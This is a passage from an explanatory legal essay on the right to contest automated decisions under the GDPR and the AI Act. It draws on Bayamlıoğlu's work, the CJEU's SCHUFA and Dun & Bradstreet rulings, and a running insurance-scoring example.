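**Overlooked evidence that overrules the result.** Here the applicant accepts that the model drew the right conclusion from its features, but presents evidence that those features didn't cover. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating, who produces her handwritten notes and the version history of her essay. They rely on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that one should base beliefs on all the available evidence. They also prove that the best possible model with extra features makes no more mistakes on average than the best possible model without them. But the school has no such model to put her notes into, so she has to persuade a person that they should change the result, and the two sides end up negotiating.

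They say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all of this. The case is strongest for overlooked evidence, since Article 22(3) lets data subjects express their point of view. For the disagreement between models, they rely on a broad reading of the right to explanation and on Recital 71, under which controllers should minimise errors. The original dispute arose because that recital isn't binding. Showing people this disagreement would also require the bank to train many models instead of one.

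### Challenging the rules themselves

None of the three kinds of evidence can be used to challenge the decision-maker's norms. A decision is epistemically correct relative to whatever threshold the bank has chosen, so the evidence doesn't help a customer who thinks that 0.70 is too low or 20% too much. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such challenges aside because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, and a decision-maker finds it hard to reject an argument based on its own principles. They acknowledge that people may also contest decisions on ethical grounds, for instance because the data reflect past discrimination, but their framework doesn't cover Bayamlıoğlu's second ground of challenge, against the decisional norms. It also doesn't cover cases where an insurer's interests conflict with its customer's, which they leave to future work.

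Freiesleben and colleagues are also sceptical of Algocate, a formal system by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer that tries to cover norms and generates arguments for and against a decision. They find the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because someone first has to write down all the decision norms in logical form and rank the strength of the possible arguments.

In *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020), Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues argue that an explanation does not in itself show whether a decision complied with the rules. They propose that every contestable system come with a "compliance contract", a formal list of rules that a computer can check when someone complains. Their example is Lufthansa, whose automated prices rose by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Germany's competition authority investigated and cleared the airline. Aler Tubella and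 colleagues suggest two checkable rules based on the authority's concerns. The airline must sell out its cheaper fare classes before it offers more expensive ones, and the prices in a class must stay within 30% of their five-year average for the same route and day. To check a contested fare, the airline also needs records of what it had sold at the time and the version of the algorithm it was using.

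Even in this small example, somebody had to decide that "comparable to previous years' prices" means within 30%. Aler Tubella and colleagues concede that complicated norms are hard to capture accurately, and they expect their method to work best where the regulation is clear and depends little on the outside world.

The objection is weaker against Bayamlıoğlu's model, which does not require a computer to reach the verdict. The customer needs only the three rules that produced her surcharge, not the rest of the insurer's rulebook. The drawback is that she has no procedure for determining whether the insurer's reasons are acceptable. If she and the insurer disagree, someone else has to decide.

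## When disclosure falls short: the later article and the courts

The 2018 article is about what a person must know to contest an automated decision, but an insurer may be unable to tell her, or may have a legal reason not to. In *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, published in *Regulation & Governance* online in 2021 and in print in October 2022, Bayamlıoğlu considers how the person can get this knowledge or something that serves the same purpose. The EU's Court of Justice has since decided two cases about credit scores that settle part of what she can demand.

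### Two layers of transparency

Bayamlıoğlu reads Article 22 as a *due process* provision, with the right to contest as its core remedy. Due process is the principle that anyone facing a serious decision is entitled to a fair procedure, which usually includes hearing the reasons and having a chance to answer them. The right entitles the insurance customer to a real chance to argue for a lower premium, but not to the lower premium itself, and the controller has to disclose whatever she needs to make that argument. The later article keeps this position from the 2018 paper and adds a distinction between two layers of ways to secure transparency.

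The first layer is understandable information that the controller gives a person under Articles 13 to 15. Bayamlıoğlu argues that technical complexity, together with concerns about competition and the integrity of the system, can make this kind of transparency infeasible or even legally impossible. The abstract gives no examples, but the insurer could plausibly raise all three objections. Its seventh feature combines sixty things, and nobody can interpret it. A rival could copy the model if the insurer published the weights. Customers who knew that searching for deep-fryers cost them money could search in a private browser window, which would make the score less predictive.

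The second layer consists of administrative, procedural and technical measures: design choices that make a system easier to interpret, institutional oversight, and scrutiny of the algorithm. The insurer could build its score from thirty named features instead of twelve compressed ones. A regulator could inspect the model in confidence. Outside testers could submit thousands of invented customer profiles that differ only in one search, and compare the premiums.

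Some computer scientists would insist on the first of these. In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) cites Cynthia Rudin's argument that explanations added afterwards to a black-box model are inadequate for high-stakes decisions, so developers should use interpretable models from the start.

Oversight can replace some of the customer's knowledge but not all of it. A regulator with access to everyone's records can find out whether people who search for deep-fryers eat more fried food, which the customer could never establish from her own file. But the regulator doesn't know that her son made the search. Only she can correct that, and only if she knows that the search affected the decision. A system that relied entirely on oversight would therefore miss simple mistakes like this one.

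Bayamlıoğlu combines measures from both layers into four regulatory options for implementing Article 22 and examines whether the measures are compatible with the GDPR. Bayamlıoğlu's doctoral thesis at Tilburg, *Transparency for contesting automated decisions* (2023), supervised by Leenes and Hildebrandt, covers the same subject under EU law more widely.

### When a score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) interpreted Article 22 for the first time in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. It gave a lender negative information about a woman the Court calls OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong.

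SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It refused to disclose which elements it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

If that was right, SCHUFA would owe OQ no information about the logic of an automated decision because it had not made one. The lender might owe her the information but generally would not have it. To close this gap, the CJEU read "decision" broadly, holding that calculating a score is an automated decision if a client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

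In the insurance example, suppose the analytics company calculates the customer's score of 0.72, and the insurer adds the surcharge whenever a score reaches 0.70. The analytics company would then probably be making a decision itself, and the customer could demand an explanation from it directly. If the company had only sold the insurer software, she would have to ask the insurer.

The ruling does not quantify how strongly a client must rely on a score. Mike reads it together with decisions by national courts and data protection authorities, and concludes that an intermediate result counts if it materially shapes the outcome. On this reading, a decision stays within Article 22 despite an employee's review if the employee has no criteria for interpreting the result or no authority to depart from it. That would address many of the nominal reviews that concerned Bayamlıoğlu.

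The CJEU also narrowed a gap left by Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which does not cover decisions that a statute authorises. Bayamlıoğlu expected protection for these decisions to be uneven. Drawing on Recital 71, the Court held that the safeguards in such a statute must include at least human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view and a right to challenge the decision.

### What the controller has to explain

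The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019.

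The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. After losing, the agency supplied nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, nevertheless decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision in court.

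The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert wanted:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check that all this was true.

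The CJEU did not adopt this list. After considering the wording, context and purpose of Article 15, it held that people have a right to the information mainly so that they can effectively express their point of view and contest the decision. If they cannot understand the reasons for a decision before they challenge it, those rights do not fully serve their purpose. The Court concluded that Article 15 gives the data subject "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result.

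The Court's interpretation is very close to Bayamlıoğlu's reasoning and goes against Wachter and colleagues, who had read Article 15 as covering only a system's general functionality. They were right that Recital 71 creates no obligation of its own, but the Court used it to interpret Article 15, which does create one.

The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of her personal data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. This agrees with Bayamlıoğlu's view that a challenger does not need the algorithm itself. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. CK could learn from it whether she was refused the contract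 because of a wrong address, but not whether an address is a good reason to refuse anyone a phone contract.

The words "actually applied" also required the agency to explain any difference between the real assessment and the one it had described to CK.

The Court also held that complexity does not relieve a controller of the duty to explain. Bayamlıoğlu had treated complexity as a limit on the first layer, and it may still be a technical limit. But an insurer that cannot explain its seventh feature can no longer expect a court to accept complexity as an excuse. The insurer might have to rebuild the score from features it can explain, which is one of Bayamlıoğlu's second-layer measures.

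### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law excluded access to personal data, as a rule, if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a national legislature cannot fix the result in advance. If a controller thinks the information contains a trade secret, it must hand that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the data subject may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted for CK.

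The controller can therefore no longer decide the question alone, but the data subject doesn't automatically get access either. An authority might examine the insurer's weights, confirm that the search added 0.11, and tell the customer only that. She could then dispute the search but not look for other weaknesses in the model. Mike similarly warns that selective disclosure may be of limited use to people looking for bias or errors.

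### What the rulings secure

Neither ruling uses Bayamlıoğlu's four headings, but one can compare them with what the Court requires.

| Information | What the rulings secure | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Features and weights | Which of her personal data the controller used, and possibly how different data would have changed the result | A general right to every weight |
| Normativity | The procedure and principles that produced the result | Evidence that the inferences are sound, and a justification for the threshold and the consequence |
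| Context and further consequences | Possibly, what would have led to another result | Where the score goes next, for which she has to use other parts of Article 15 |
| Responsible actors | An explanation from the scoring company itself, if its score is decisive | Who designed the system, and what interests they had |

The ruling's largest omission is justification. It requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it got from CK's data to her score, but not to prove that those data predict unpaid phone bills. Nor does it require the operator to defend the minimum score it sets for a contract of €10 a month. That threshold could be especially hard to challenge where two companies are involved. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the agency's score is a decision, but the client sets the threshold, and the client's own decision may fall outside Article 22 if an employee really considers the case.

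National law and enforcement have sometimes gone further. The German statute at issue in SCHUFA permitted scoring only if a scientifically recognised statistical method showed that the data were relevant, and it prohibited scores based only on addresses. A customer could use such a rule to challenge an inference, although the referring court seriously doubted that this statute was compatible with Article 22.

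According to Mike, Sweden's data protection authority fined Klarna Bank in March 2022 over its explanation of automated credit decisions. Klarna had listed the types of data it used, but the authority wanted it to also state which circumstances always lead to a refusal. A rule that certain circumstances lead to refusal is a decisional norm in Bayamlıoğlu's sense, but a bank can disclose such a rule without justifying it.

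### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Unlike Article 22, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it still applies when an employee is involved. It covers decisions that rely on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and health insurance pricing. But Article 86 gives no right to contest the decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation.

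It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed a new timetable for the rules on high-risk systems, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. According to Digital Policy Alert, the agreement sets fixed dates for Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Article 86 also depends on the high-risk classification, so the insurance customer should check which date applies to health insurance before she cites that article.

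The separate Digital Omnibus on data could change the GDPR itself. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the Commission wanted to move Article 22 away from a general ban. The Commission's proposal would have allowed an automated decision under the contract exception even if a human could have made it. That would have undercut Bayamlıoğlu's argument that a lender cannot call automation necessary just because it is cheaper.

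A proposed change to Article 12(5) could hinder a challenge just as much. EDRi (2026) objects that it would let controllers refuse, delay or charge for access requests that they consider abusive or that do not exclusively serve data protection purposes. A controller might well use these grounds against a customer who asks for her features so that she can dispute her premium.

The member states' first compromise appeared to EDRi to drop the change to Article 22. By late June the member states had discussed five compromise texts, and the version then before them amended fourteen articles of the GDPR, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). White mentions no change to Article 22 in summarizing the position they agreed on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament to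 settle its own position in February.

### Audits or individual challenges

One might conclude from how long these cases took that individual challenges are the wrong tool. OQ complained in October 2018, the CJEU ruled in December 2023, and her case then had to go back to the court in Wiesbaden. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that judgment in 2025. Few people would litigate for years over a phone contract, and those with the least money and time are the least likely to.

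Many proposals, especially in the United States, have therefore favoured measures that apply to whole systems, such as audits and impact assessments. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, whom Mike cites, warned in 2017 of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation looks like a remedy but gives little protection. An audit can also find discrimination that no single customer could see.

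But an auditor would mostly measure how a system performs across many people. If the insurer's model is right for 95% of its customers, it might pass the audit, and the customer whose son used her laptop would still pay the surcharge. One reason for an individual right is that she is owed an answer about her own premium, even if the model is good on average. Another is that she knows things about her case that no auditor will look for. If enough customers report the same mistake, an auditor can use their complaints to decide what to check.

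The two approaches work better together, and the GDPR contains both. Mike similarly concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary but insufficient without genuine human oversight, rights to challenge and impact assessments.

Individual challenges do not have to take years either. Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card issuer must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, and may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Under the GDPR, a controller normally has one month to report what it has done about a request under Article 22. But the GDPR does not suspend the surcharge while the customer waits, or specify what standard the insurer's employee should apply to her challenge.
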